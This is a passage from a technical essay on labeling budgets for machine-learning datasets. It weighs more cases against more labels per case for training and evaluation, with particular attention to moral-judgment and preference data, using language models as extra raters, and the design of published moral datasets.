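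She can estimate the slopes from a pilot dataset. If training on all the cases gives a much better model than training on half of them, the curve is still steep. If the two models perform about the same, she can collect two more labels for each pilot case and see whether that helps.

Ipeirotis and colleagues then charged for new cases. At p = 0.6 they compared single labels with a fixed number of labels for every case:

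| Cost ratio | Labels per case when relabeling | Cases that single labeling buys for each relabeled case | Approximate accuracy of the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0.75 |

Relabeling outperformed single labeling in all three settings. Ipeirotis and colleagues conclude that its advantage grows with the cost ratio, and they report the same trend at p = 0.8. The last two rows show that relabeling gets half as many cases as single labeling at both ratios, but it gets twelve labels per case at the higher ratio and only five at the lower, which explains the larger advantage.

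The first row is surprising because single labeling did worse there despite having ten times as many cases. This is partly because it ran out of new mushrooms to label. The dataset has 8,124, and setting aside 30% for testing left about 5,700. The decision trees probably contributed too, because they can keep splitting the data until they fit wrong labels as well as right ones.

### The argument for labeling once

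Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method that estimates each rater's accuracy even if no two raters ever judge the same case. The Dawid-Skene method can't do this, because it relies on comparing raters with each other, and with one label per case it concludes that everyone is perfect. Khetan and colleagues compare each rater with a model instead:

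1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Use the model to predict an answer for every training case, and count how often each rater matches it. This gives an estimate of her error rates.
3. Combine her error rates with her answer to calculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Train the model again, weighting the possible labels by these probabilities.

The method works if the model learns the general pattern without memorizing individual errors, because someone who clicks at random will then match it less often than a careful rater. Each rater must also judge enough cases. Suppose the model is right on 80% of yes/no cases, and its errors are independent of the raters'. A rater who is right 90% of the time matches it on 74% of cases and a random clicker on 50%, so 60 cases are usually enough to identify the clicker. A rater who is right 80% of the time matches it on 68%, and 60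 cases are too few to distinguish her from the 90% rater.

Khetan and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the model's error. For yes/no questions and raters of equal quality, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to

√K / [(1 − 2β) × √L]

Here L is the total number of labels, and β is the average probability that step 3 assigns to the wrong answer. More labels per case reduce β, but for a fixed L they also mean fewer cases, which is why √K appears.

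With one label per case, β is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the factor √K/(1 − 2β) is 6.25 for one label and 4.67 for three, so three labels give the lower ceiling on error. At p = 0.9, it is 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, so one label gives the lower ceiling. The two are almost equal at p = 0.825, which Khetan and colleagues give as the threshold above which labeling each case once is best.

Khetan and colleagues' experiments favoured single labels well below the threshold. In one, 100 simulated raters labeled photographs in ten categories. Only about a fifth of the raters were always right and the rest answered at random, for an average accuracy of 28%. With a fixed number of labels, their method did best with one label per photograph, while the standard EM method did better with five than with one. Single labels also did best in comparisons using 1.2 million simulated labels and real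 crowd labels of objects in 35,000 photographs.

On the real labels, which are the most relevant evidence, the choice of method made a modest difference. With all nine or so labels per photograph, the F1 score (which balances missed objects against false alarms) was 0.433 for majority votes, 0.447 for EM and 0.451 for the new method. Training on the final, checked labels gave 0.512, so even the new method left much of the damage from wrong labels in place.

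Moral raters may be close to the threshold. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of *Scruples*, a dataset of moral judgments, in which agreement between raters was 0.38 (Krippendorff's alpha). If every case had a right verdict, both verdicts were equally common, and raters erred independently, agreement would equal (2p − 1)², where p is each rater's chance of being right. An agreement of 0.38 would then put p at about 0.81. Real raters do not meet these conditions, so this estimate is rough.

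Step 2 is a bigger problem for moral data. A rater who condemns eating meat disagrees with the predictions of a model trained mostly on people who do not, so the method gives her labels on those cases less weight, as if she were careless. With one label per case, there is no second label to show that others share her view.

### The cost ratio at which extra labels pay

Khetan and colleagues assume that unlabeled cases cost nothing, which is reasonable for photographs but not for carefully written moral dilemmas. Another step of their proof lets us include the price of a case. If a model trains on N cases whose labels are right with probability q, the ceiling on its error is proportional to 1/[(2q − 1)√N]. So N cases with such labels give about the same ceiling as N × (2q − 1)² cases with perfect labels.

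At p = 0.6 a case with one label is worth 0.04 of a perfectly labeled case. Three labels raise q to 0.648 and the value to 0.088, which is more than double but less than triple. If cases are free, three new cases are therefore a better buy than three labels for one case, and the same is true at every p between 0.5 and 1. If cases cost something, three labels win once the cost ratio is high enough:

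| Quality of one label (p) | Value of a case with one label | Value of a case with three labels | Cost ratio above which three labels are better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

This calculation has no threshold at 0.825, since it favours single labels at any p when cases are free. It fits the experiments by Khetan and colleagues better than their own threshold does. Both results are upper bounds on error, not predictions of it, and the threshold may exist only because one of the bounds is loose. However, the calculation doesn't explain why Ipeirotis and colleagues found that relabeling worked better when cases were free. The proof assumes that the model finds the best rule available to it, and a decision tree that memorizes label errors does not. Khetan and colleagues cite earlier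 work arguing that the answer also depends on how complex a pattern the model can learn.

In the table, about three labels per case is best for most plausible values of p when moral cases cost at least as much to write as to judge, and one label is best when the cases are scraped from a forum.

### Later results on text and preference data

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared two ways of using 12,000 real labels, including labels for whether statements are offensive. One gave 12,000 cases a single label each, and the other gave 4,000 cases three labels each and took the majority vote. Single labels produced better results for all three models on all four tasks.

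| Spending plan | Offensive statements, average score | Sentence relations, average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 cases, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 cases, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 cases, then two more labels for the 1,000 most suspect | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 cases with the final label from several raters (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

In the third plan, a model trained on single labels picked out the cases whose labels it rated least likely. This plan did slightly better than single labels, but all the plans are within three points of each other. Even the plan in the last row, which used at least three times as many labels, gained less than a point over single labels. The model learned so much from 12,000 single labels that better labels could add little.

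The comparison also ignores the price of a case. If a case costs as much as a label, the first plan costs 24,000 units and the second 16,000, so for the same money the second could have covered 6,000 cases instead of 4,000. Leaving out this price remains common. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes simulations in which 1,250 human judgments cover either 1,250 cases once or 250 cases five times, with no charge for the cases.

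In most experiments outside moral judgment, labeling more cases worked better than collecting more labels per case when labels were the only cost. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that, for search engines, labeling more queries worked better than finding more relevant passages per query. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) reports that repeated labels of objects in images were worth their cost only with learning methods that treat each rater separately.

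Preference data for language models is the large-scale data most similar to moral data. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. Each pair normally seems to get one label. *ResponseRank* (2025) sampled one of the four labels available for each pair in the MultiPref dataset to imitate typical practice. Yet raters often disagree in these datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters preferred different answers on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

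If those disagreements were all random errors, more single labels would eventually overcome them, but there is some evidence that this doesn't happen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set gave almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. Perhaps the uncurated pairs shared errors that don't cancel out, such as a preference for long answers, or perhaps the model had already reached the point where more data helps little. Curating pairs is different from asking more people about each one, so this result supports improving labels but doesn't show that repeated labeling is the way to do it. There seems to be no test on preference data that compares spending the same money on more cases and on more labels per case.

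Estimating rater quality from single labels has advanced, however. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers. The company cannot repeat questions or ask ones with known answers, because the users decide what to ask. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

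1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Someone who clicks at random has η = 0 and chooses each model half the time. The method needs an outside estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 chooses at the same rates as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. At μ = 0.7, it takes around 70 comparisons per user to separate attentive users from random clickers while misclassifying about 5% of each group.

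A moral dataset could copy the idea by including many different pairs of acts where most people would condemn the same act. This would reveal inattention without repeating any case. It would also penalize raters with unusual views, so the pairs would have to cover subjects on which minorities agree with the majority.

These budgets all assume that labels are noisy measurements of something stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this assumption holds to different degrees for different tasks and raters, and that the field does not yet have tools to tell how far it holds for a given answer. A single label from a nearly indifferent rater, like some in the kidney studies, records whichever answer the rater happened to give that day, and a model can average out that variation only if it sees enough similar cases.

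### A hypothetical moral budget in seconds

The cost model above assigns every label the same cost, which is usually wrong for moral cases because reading the description takes longer than answering. Suppose that preparing a case costs as much as 100 seconds of rater time, reading it takes 40 seconds and answering one question takes 10. A label from a new rater then takes 50 seconds, while a second question to a rater who has just read the case takes only 10. These figures are invented, and a researcher should time a few raters on her own cases. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends getting more out of each preference comparison when human labels are the bottleneck.

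The researcher wants to train a model to predict how wrong the average person thinks an act is, and she compares four plans for using a budget of 420,000 seconds, or about 117 hours. She has two wordings of the question, "how wrong was this?" and "how acceptable was this?", with equal and opposite biases. Differences between people, differences between occasions, and the part of a case's wrongness that the model can't infer from the description each have a variance of 1. Because of that last part, the model has to see many cases to learn the general pattern.

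| Plan | Seconds per case | Cases | Random error in a case's label | Wording bias | Error variance of the model's rule (first plan = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater, one wording | 150 | 2,800 | 2 | Stays | 100 |
| One rater, both wordings | 160 | 2,625 | 2 | Cancels | 107 |
| Two raters, same wording | 200 | 2,100 | 1 | Stays | 89 |
| Two raters, one wording each | 200 | 2,100 | 1 | Cancels | 89 |

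The last column is proportional to (1 + random error)/N, where the 1 is the part that the model can't infer. The column leaves out wording bias, which adding cases doesn't remove. The second plan assumes that another answer from the same rater a few seconds later gives no new information about the person or the occasion.

At these prices, the last plan is best. Giving two raters different wordings costs no more than asking them both the same question. The second plan labels 6% fewer cases and removes the wording bias, but it leaves all the random error. It also needs counterbalancing, in case raters stick to their first answer.

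The best number of raters per case follows from minimizing (τ² + σ²/K) × (ρ + K), where σ² is the random error of one label and τ² is the variation that the model can't infer:

K = √(ρ × σ² / τ²)

In this example ρ = 100/50 = 2, σ² = 2 and τ² = 1, so K = 2. When cases are free, the formula gives K = 0, which in practice means one label per case. Khetan and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their experiments.

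If the researcher takes her cases from a forum at no cost, the first plan now covers 8,400 cases, and the last plan's error variance is 33% higher than the first's. She should use one rater per case and alternate the two wordings between cases. Alternating costs nothing and cancels the average bias over the dataset. Individual labels stay biased, however, and she can't find out whether the two wordings work differently on certain kinds of case.

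Asking each rater a second question becomes a better choice as case descriptions get longer. If a case takes 200 seconds to read, adding a second rater takes 210 seconds, while asking the first rater a second question still takes 10. The error variance is then 12% higher with two raters than with one rater and one wording, but only 3% higher when one rater answers both questions.

Checking for careless raters takes little time in any of these plans. If every rater judges 60 cases and sees six of the clear ones a second time, this adds an average of about 5 seconds per label, and the last plan covers 2,000 cases instead of 2,100.

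None of the four plans removes an error caused by a misleading description. They also give little information about the spread of views on any single case. Using 22 raters per case would give a usable soft label even when opinion is evenly split, but the budget would then cover only 350 cases. A model that can pool similar cases will still learn the proportions from single answers by thousands of people, but nobody could check its predictions for any one case against the data.

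### Language models as extra raters

A language model can label a case for much less than a person. In the Skywork project, labeling a pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took a trained annotator from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) for both input and output, a model would label a 300-token case for $0.0006, or $0.0026 if it also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Prices vary between models and change often, but even at ten times this price, a label with reasoning would cost about a quarter as much as the cheapest human one.

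Asking a model the same question ten times and treating the answers as ten raters gains very little, because the model makes mostly the same mistakes on every call. Reiter and colleagues found a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 between repeated runs, which means that two runs differ on about 4.5% of cases if both answers are equally common. Suppose each call is wrong 20% of the time. If the variation between runs is pure chance, removing all of it would reduce the error to about 18.5%. A majority vote of five independent people who are each wrong 20% of the time would reduce it to about 6%.

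Changing the prompt helps only a little more. Omar and colleagues compared five ways of prompting and found that a majority vote over three prompts let models stand in for a human rater in 41% of trials, compared with 37% for the simplest prompt alone.

Their definition of "stand in" is a statistical test, which a researcher can run on her own data before paying for model labels. It needs a sample of cases with at least three human labels each, and about 100 cases are often enough:

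1. Draw a random sample of the cases, with repetition, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among these labels.
3. Replace one label per case with the model's and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, its label raises agreement or lowers it by less than a tenth of the human disagreement.

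Human agreement on Scruples is 0.38, so disagreement is 0.62 and the model may lower agreement by about 0.06. Unlike earlier tests, this test works when different people labeled different cases, which is common in crowdsourced data.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On Scruples, the three Gemini models raised the panel's agreement from 0.38 to between 0.43 and 0.45, while the small open models lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.27. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model will work on her dataset because it worked on another moral dataset, or that any one of several models will.

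Passing shows only that the model fits in with the human raters. In the one dataset with independent right answers, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that matched or beat people's accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Moral datasets have no such answers, so the test can't detect a bias that the model shares with the raters. The test also becomes too easy when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but started to pass below it. Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement of at least 0.2, which many contested moral cases would not reach.

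A model can also pass the test while ignoring a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a large group and a small one with different views, and a model that followed the large group often passed. They recommend testing each group separately if the researcher knows which raters belong to it. Otherwise, she can use a stricter version of the test that also fails models whose labels are too uniform, which matters if she wants to capture the spread of views.

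It is safer to use cheap model labels to choose which cases need more human labels. If a human rater and a model are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 94% of those. The researcher can accept the shared answers, ask two more people about each remaining case, and take the majority of the three human answers. This gets 89.6% of all verdicts right with an average of 1.64 human labels per case. Asking three people about every case is equally accurate but takes three labels per case.

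Relabeling only the cases where a model disagrees with the first rater shifts the labels on divided cases towards the model's answer. The same bias arises when dataset makers relabel only the answers that look wrong to them. The researcher can measure this bias by also asking two more people about a random sample of the cases where the model and the first rater agreed.

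## Labels per case in test sets and in published moral datasets

Labeling each case once can be efficient for training, because a model learns from many similar cases and errors in both directions partly cancel. Errors can't cancel this way when a single test case is scored. If the test label for the woman in the park is wrong, a model that judges her correctly loses a point every time somebody runs the test.

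### What a wrong test label costs

Suppose a model gives the target verdict on a share a of the cases, the test labels do so on a share q, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model and the label match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.9, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. All three scores are too low, and the gap between the last two models shrinks from five points to four. But the models are still ranked correctly, and adding cases makes the smaller gap easier to detect. Doubtful labels are therefore tolerable for ranking models, as long as the errors don't favour one of them.

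Test labels often share the bias of the training labels, because both usually come from the same collection. Suppose a misleading wording has reversed the labels on a tenth of the cases. Model A learned this bias in training, so it matches all the reversed labels, and it is right on 90% of the other cases. Model B avoided the bias, so it matches none of the reversed labels, but it is right on 95% of the other cases. Model A scores 91% and model B scores 85.5%. As with any wording bias, adding cases or raters will not correct the ranking.

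A label can also be too simple. If 55% of people condemn the woman and 45% do not, a majority vote gives full marks to a model that puts the share at 55% and to one that puts it at 99%. To tell them apart, the researcher has to compare each prediction with the proportions among the raters. The average absolute gap between prediction and proportions depends on how many raters there are:

| Labels per case | Model that predicts 55% | Model that predicts 99% |
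| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

With one label per case, the overconfident model looks better, because every label is 0 or 100% and leaning towards the majority gives the smallest average gap. Squaring the gaps solves this even without more labels, giving an average of 0.25 for the accurate model and 0.44 for the overconfident one. So the number of labels a test needs depends on how the researcher calculates the score.

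### Simulated test sets with many labels per case

The largest study of this question is *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025). They fitted a simulation to five sets of real labels, which cover toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive texts from a cross-cultural dataset (D3CODE), and two questions about tweets on jobs. In the simulation, model A gives each answer as often as people do. Model B does too, except that 30% of its answers are noise. Each case gets K human labels and K answers from each model, and a significance test checks whether A scores better than B. Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest total number of human labels at which the test detects that A is better.

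They used four scores, of which two show the contrast best. Accuracy compares the majority vote of a model's answers with the majority vote of the raters. Total variation adds up the gaps between the model's proportions and the raters' proportions. The table gives the smallest sufficient total for each, with the approximate number of cases and the labels per case in brackets:

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
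| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (8 × 120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1,000 × 1) | 500 (6 × 80) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (1,250 × 2) | 1,000 (7 × 140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (6 × 40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 (5 × 100) | 250 (1 × 240) |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 labels or fewer are enough for every dataset on at least one score, and that the smallest sufficient number of labels almost always came from collecting more than 10 per case. The second conclusion holds for total variation, but on four of the five datasets accuracy was best with one or two labels per case.

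Majority votes explain the difference. Suppose 80% of people call an act wrong, model A does so at the same rate, and noise lowers model B's rate to 71%. With one answer each, model A matches a rater 68% of the time and model B 63% of the time. With 25 answers each, the majority is almost always "wrong" for the raters and both models, so the gap falls to about one point and the vote hides most of the noise the test was meant to detect. The same budget also covers only a twenty-fifth as many cases.

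The case numbers in the right-hand column are a reason to be cautious about copying these designs. Eight comments are enough in the simulation because model B is noisy on every case. A real model may do well on cases about lying and badly on cases about property, and a test with eight cases would probably miss that. The single tweet is an artefact of the fit, because in the simulated data for that question the most common of the 12 answers gets about 27% of the labels on every tweet, give or take half a point, so one tweet is as informative as another.

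The favoured number of labels per case also depends on the statistical tool. When Pandita and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for total variation on the five datasets, the intervals were narrowest with between one and eight labels per case, whereas the significance tests favoured more labels. They say they have not validated the results on newly collected data because collecting it would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

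### When the same raters judge every case

In that simulation, each case's raters are independent of the raters of every other case. Real raters judge many cases, and a lenient rater is lenient on all of them. If the share of cases that a rater calls "wrong" has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters, a panel of five will misstate the population's rate by about 4.5 points, however many cases it judges, and a panel of 100 will misstate it by about one point.

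In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how using the same raters throughout affects a test. They used DICES because all 123 of its raters judged all 350 conversations, and they resampled the real answers instead of fitting a distribution. They drew either new raters for each conversation or one panel for all of them. With the average absolute gap between proportions as the score, 1,000 labels were enough in both versions. The best design was 25 conversations with 40 labels each when the raters were new for each conversation, and 10 conversations with 100 labels each when the panel stayed the same.

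Keeping track of the raters required more labels when the models were closer together. With 20% noise instead of 30%, the total for that score rose from 1,000 labels to 2,500, and even 50,000 labels from a fixed panel were not enough to separate the models by accuracy. On the toxic comments, where the same raters judged 20 comments at a time, accounting for these batches raised the total from 500 labels to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for the absolute gap.

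The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers tried at most 100 labels per case, so the best number for DICES could be higher. Their two studies also gave different results for accuracy on DICES. The fitted simulation needed 1,000 labels with one per case, while the resampling needed 5,000 with 40 per case, even with new raters for each conversation. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, because a test that treats a panel's answers as independent will overstate its precision.

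Ratings on a graded scale seem to need even more labels. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations for scales such as "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". They found that five to ten labels per case were too few for many common scores, and that a test with 1,000 cases needed at least 25 raters per case to detect a difference in average absolute error. That is 25,000 labels, compared with 1,000 in the other simulations, partly because the simulated models differed less. When they instead counted the cases on which each model came closer to the raters, adding cases helped more than adding raters. If one model's error on a case is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, small changes in the raters' average usually leave the same model ahead, so more raters per case add little.

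### One rating on twice as many documents

Research on machine translation supports the opposite advice. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Each language pair had 181 documents, and three translators judged every translation. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. For each pair of simulated studies, they checked whether every significant difference between systems in the first study was in the same direction in the second.

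Riley and colleagues compared one rating on each of n documents with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. The single ratings gave the more stable ranking in both languages at every budget. Under a simple model, single ratings are better whether raters or documents cause more noise, although Riley and colleagues say that the best choice depends on which does. The arithmetic is the same as for asking one rater repeatedly, with documents in place of raters. For a fixed number of ratings, the error variance of the average difference between two systems grows with the number of ratings per document, so a second rating on the same document is never better than a rating on a new one. If documents cost money, the square-root formula for training budgets applies here too and can justify more than one rating per document.

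How raters were assigned mattered more than how many ratings were collected. When the same translator judged all systems' versions of a document, a harsh translator lowered all their scores together, which hardly affected the ranking. This roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment. The same should hold for moral tests in which people rate several models' answers, and assigning raters this way costs nothing extra.

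### Why the studies disagree

Riley and colleagues estimated which system is better on average. Each rating measures quality directly, and a rating that is too high on one document cancels one that is too low on another. Total variation measures how far a model's proportions are from people's on each case. A rough estimate of people's proportions makes this gap look larger for every model, and because the gap is never negative, these errors don't cancel across cases. Only more labels on the same case reduce them.

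So the conflict mostly disappears when the score is the same. With accuracy, which treats each case as having one verdict, the first simulations by Pandita and colleagues also favoured more cases over more labels per case on most datasets. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more cases for matching the majority verdict and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

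The translators were experts who did this work regularly, while judgments of offensiveness come from a public that disagrees for good reasons. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not carry over to non-experts. They also compared real systems, and because the strengths of those systems vary by document, using more documents helps. The simulations instead used a model that was worse everywhere.

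When people compare two models' answers directly, the number of judgments needed depends on how close the models are. By the standard formula, detecting that people prefer one model 60% of the time takes about 200 independent judgments (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). At 55% it takes about 800, and at 52% about 4,900. These figures assume that nobody answers "equal". *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties are concentrated in close comparisons, and that counting them shrinks the measured preference, so more judgments are needed. A moral test that lets raters call two acts equally wrong should allow for this.

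### What the published datasets contain

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes ETHICS, the first large moral dataset for language models. Online workers wrote most of its cases, and other workers relabeled them. In the same year, Forbes and colleagues published *Social Chemistry 101*, a collection of everyday rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Lourie and colleagues also published *Scruples* that year, which uses readers' verdicts on personal stories from Reddit and workers' comparisons of pairs of actions. Jiang and colleagues then combined several such datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank to train Delphi (2021), a system that answers moral questions.

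DICES and D3CODE cover safety and offensiveness, which are close to moral judgment. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Community Alignment, a preference dataset, from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Many of these people's choices involve values. The paper compares the dataset with two older ones, HH from the AI company Anthropic and PRISM, for which 1,500 recruits talked to chatbots.

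| Dataset | Cases (N) | Labels per case (K) | Format | Same rater asked twice? | Treatment of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS, written cases | Over 130,000, including the stories below | 5 for most tasks, 3 for virtues, 7 for well-being | One per task, such as "clearly wrong" or not | None described | Dropped, usually unless 4 of 5 agreed |
| ETHICS, Reddit stories | 11,000 | At least 100 votes | In the wrong or not | None described | Dropped below 95% agreement |
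| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules | Mostly 1 | 12 different questions per rule | None described | Raters guess how many people would agree |
| Scruples, stories | 32,000 | About 20 on average | Who was in the wrong? | None described | Counts kept |
| Scruples, pairs of actions | 10,000 | 5 | Which is less ethical? | None described | Counts kept |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million | 1 | Yes/no, free text, comparison | None described | One judgment per example |
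| DICES | 350 | 123 | 16 safety questions | None described | All answers kept |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | Varies (4,309 raters in total) | How offensive? | None described | All answers kept |
| HH | 169,352 | 1 | Choice between chatbot answers | None described | Raters not identified |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Choice between chatbot answers | None described | Answers kept by rater |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Best of four chatbot answers | Attention tests, no repeats described | Answers kept by rater |

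Researchers have mostly collected either a few labels on each of many cases or many labels on each of a few cases. DICES has enough labels per conversation to measure the spread of opinion on each one, but it has only 350 conversations. Most large sets have one to five labels per case, which suits measuring accuracy but is too few for a test of proportions. According to Pandita and colleagues, the usual practice of collecting three to five labels comes from research on training models, not on evaluating them.

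Even with 10 raters per prompt, Community Alignment measures preferences only roughly. If half of the population prefers one of the four answers, the share among 10 raters has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Ten raters are enough to show that people disagree but not how much.

### What filtering does to a test

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and discarded examples on which the workers disagreed. This filter can still let divisive cases through. If a population is evenly divided on a case, at least four of five raters will agree with each other 37.5% of the time. (If the four must also match the label the writer intended, the figure is 19%.) Suppose a tenth of the written cases divided people evenly, and 95% of people agreed on each of the rest. About 4% of the cases that passed the filter would then be evenly divided,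 with labels that depend on who happened to answer.

This hardly matters while models make many mistakes. But a model that gave the common verdict on every clear case would still miss about half of those divided cases and score around 98%. A higher score would reflect luck or knowledge of the particular raters.

The stricter filter on the Reddit stories removes nearly all divided cases, but it doesn't collect 100 independent opinions, because Hendrycks and colleagues counted upvotes on comments that gave a verdict, and readers could see what others had written. They also compiled about 1,000 disputed stories, in which each side got 40 to 60% of the vote, and tested whether models' uncertainty could distinguish these from the clear ones. The language models of 2020 did poorly. The best one assigned higher uncertainty to a disputed story than to a clear one 69% of the time, and guessing would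 give 50%.

Cultural differences are harder to judge from the published figures. Ten English-speaking raters from India relabeled each short commonsense test case, and their majority vote matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The individual answers might show whether that is right, but the researchers report that they did not save the raw data.

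### One question, asked once

None of the datasets seems to ask people the same moral question in two wordings. The 12 questions in Social Chemistry 101 cover different matters, such as cultural pressure and legality. The Norm Bank has several formats, but Jiang and colleagues produced them largely by rewording existing labels. If a rater misread the original question, the mistake carries over into every version.

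Preference data can miss disagreement among raters when the answer options are too similar. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models each produce sets of four answers to everyday requests. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, although many people in all five countries studied preferred such answers. If all four options are secular, a rater who prefers a traditional answer can't choose one, and adding more raters won't reveal that preference. Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

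The descriptions of these datasets also don't mention any rater judging the same case twice. Some raters may have done so, since researchers often report such checks only in an appendix or not at all. Without published second answers, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement in these data is firm and how much comes from raters who waver. If 60 of 100 raters call a chatbot's reply unsafe, a model that predicts 75% might be closer to people's settled views than one that predicts 60%, but it would still score worse on the test.

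A new moral test set could avoid most of these gaps at moderate cost. With 12,000 labels, a researcher could collect one label on each of 2,000 cases and 50 labels on each of another 200. The first set would measure a model's accuracy against single answers to within about one percentage point, and the second would measure the share of raters giving each answer to within about seven points per case. Asking 10 of the 50 raters again some weeks later would add 2,000 labels and show how much of the disagreement comes from raters changing their own answers. The researcher should split the 50 raters between two wordings, use different raters for different cases where possible, and publish every answer with an anonymous rater identifier.
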